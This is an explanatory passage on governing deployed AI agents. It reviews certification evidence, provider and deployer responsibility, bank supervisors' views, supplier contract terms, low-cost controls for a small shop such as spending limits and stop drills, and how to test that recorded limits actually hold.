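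Simply comparing certified and uncertified organisations is misleading because better organisations may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose factories that later become certified have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while other factories have 5. After certification, the figures are 3 and 4.5. The gap is now 1.5 injuries, but it was already 1 before certification. Only the additional 0.5 could be an effect of certification.

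Levine and Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. They compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the main international standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

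Sales growth is weak evidence of better control. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can bring in orders even if nothing changes on the factory floor.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel measured harm more directly in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024). They used US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Safer workplaces were more likely to become certified, which confirms that selection is a problem. But after certification, injuries and illnesses fell by about 20% compared with matched uncertified workplaces.

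That is encouraging evidence that a management system can improve safety, but matching cannot remove every difference. A new director who cares about safety might seek certification and replace dangerous machines in the same year, and the new machines could account for much of the improvement.

The closest equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, carry out internal audits and have senior management review the results. No study yet appears to have compared certified organisations with matched uncertified ones.

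Such a study would be difficult because nobody collects standard figures on wrong refunds or excessive permissions, as employers do for injuries. The safety research makes it plausible that an AI management system could reduce failures, but deployers can't use it to estimate by how much. A company with 40 branches could produce better evidence by introducing the system in 20 of them, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' errors a year later.

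### Whether providers should carry the burden

Making the provider responsible seems both fairer and cheaper. The provider trained the model, knows its weaknesses and can correct a flaw once for every customer. If 1,000 deployers each spend 40 hours testing the same model, they spend 40,000 hours largely repeating one another's work, and many of them lack the skills to do it well.

This argument is right about flaws in the model itself. But the provider can't see the deployer's other systems, and the deployer decides whether the model only drafts letters or also makes payments. The provider should therefore test the model, disclose its weaknesses and supply a way to stop it, while the deployer should set permissions and overall limits and check the results.

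Financial regulators go further and hold the deployer accountable for the whole use of an AI system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank that outsources the development or hosting of an AI system generally remains accountable for the system's risks. The FCA takes the same view of UK firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). A large bank therefore has good reason to demand more from its suppliers, but a small firm may bear the same responsibility without the bargaining power to do so.

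### What a supplier contract can and cannot secure

A contract is most useful when it describes the agent's authority in testable terms. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. These limits would be much easier to enforce than a promise that the agent will "act responsibly".

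Mayer Brown also advises banks to have the supplier report actions outside these limits, even if the supplier owes compensation only for serious breaches. A harmless breach may reveal a fault before it leads to a loss. Any extension of the agent's access or autonomy should go through an agreed approval process.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests further contract terms on audit rights, incident notification, help with investigations, the use of customer data for training, and liability. A supplier may rent the underlying model from another company, and Greenberg Traurig warns that the bank can then depend on a company it has no contract with. The bank's contract with the supplier can at least require the supplier to name that company and pass on its warnings.

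Even a good contract has limits:

| The contract can require | It cannot ensure |
|---|---|
| Compensation for a fault | That the compensation covers the loss |
| Notice of an incident within 24 hours | That the supplier notices the incident |
| Actions only within agreed limits | That the model never attempts anything else |
| Help with an investigation | That customers or regulators blame the supplier |

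If the online shop's contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees (€24,000) and a 45-minute fault in its refund agent costs €270,000, the shop has to bear at least €246,000. A limit in the payment system would protect the shop better than the contract, because it works even when the supplier breaks its promise.

Insurance may not cover losses caused by AI systems. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers payments an AI agent makes by mistake.

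### Whether small organisations can afford the controls

A furniture shop with 12 employees has nobody to validate models, run stop drills or work nights, and it can't spread the cost of a risk department over millions of customers as a bank can. If every deployer had to meet a bank's standard, small firms would either give up useful tools or ignore the rules, and large competitors would gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

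This objection is a convincing argument against copying a bank's procedures. The US supervisors accept a version of it, since they generally exclude smaller banks from the April guidance. But they make an exception for small banks with significant exposure to model risk. The same reasoning applies to other firms, so a shop whose agent can empty its bank account needs strong controls even if it employs few people.

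For the furniture shop, which uses an agent to answer emails, refund customers and reorder stock, a minimum set might be:

| Control | To set up | Each month |
|---|---|---|
| A one-page list of AI systems and what each can spend, send or change | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| A separate account for each agent, without administrator rights | 2 hours | – |
| A daily spending limit set at the bank or payment company | 1 hour | – |
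| The owner's approval for new payees, deletions and emails to more than 50 people | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| A weekly check of payments and a few messages against the shop's own records | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Two people who can stop each agent, with a practice run twice a year | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| A backup that the agents can't reach | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

On these rough estimates, the controls take 10 hours to set up and 4 hours a month, or 58 hours in the first year. If the agent saves five hours a week for 48 weeks, it saves 240 hours, and the controls take up about a quarter of that. If it saves only one hour a week, the controls take more time than it saves. In that case, the shop should let the agent draft emails and propose refunds but not send or pay anything, which makes most of the controls unnecessary.

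If time is short, the shop should start with the separate account and the spending limit, which take three hours to set up and then work without attention. Someone other than the person who set up the agent needs to do the weekly check. A bookkeeper who already visits the shop could do it.

Nobody watches the agent at night, so the spending limit has to be an amount the shop can afford to lose before morning. The limit doesn't stop the agent from sending a wrong or insulting email, so a shop that can't accept that risk should have a person send the emails.

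### Whether added procedure produces documents rather than control

Critics of management systems argue that organisations produce whatever their auditors check. An auditor can read a policy in an afternoon but would need weeks to find out whether anyone follows it, so staff learn to write good policies. The paperwork takes time away from monitoring the AI systems. It can also make people less careful, because a manager who sees five signatures on an approval may assume that somebody has looked at the details.

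The Knight Capital case supports this objection, because before its trading failure the firm had reviewed itself and found that it complied with the market access rule. The OCC's framework could have a similar effect if banks document its 16 components for the examiner and change nothing else.

The 20% fall in injuries is evidence that procedure does not always end this way. The difference is probably whether a document changes what people or software do. An approval's end date, for example, is a control only if software enforces it. An organisation can ask what would change if each document disappeared, and drop those whose loss would change nothing, unless the law requires them.

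The independent checker can apply the same idea to the register by testing the entries instead of reading them. The checker picks ten recorded limits at random and tries to exceed each in a safe test, such as by submitting a refund of €51 where the limit is €50. If three of the ten attempts succeed, the register is badly wrong, and the owners have specific faults to fix. If all ten limits hold, up to a quarter of the limits in a large register could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the checker should test another ten the following month.
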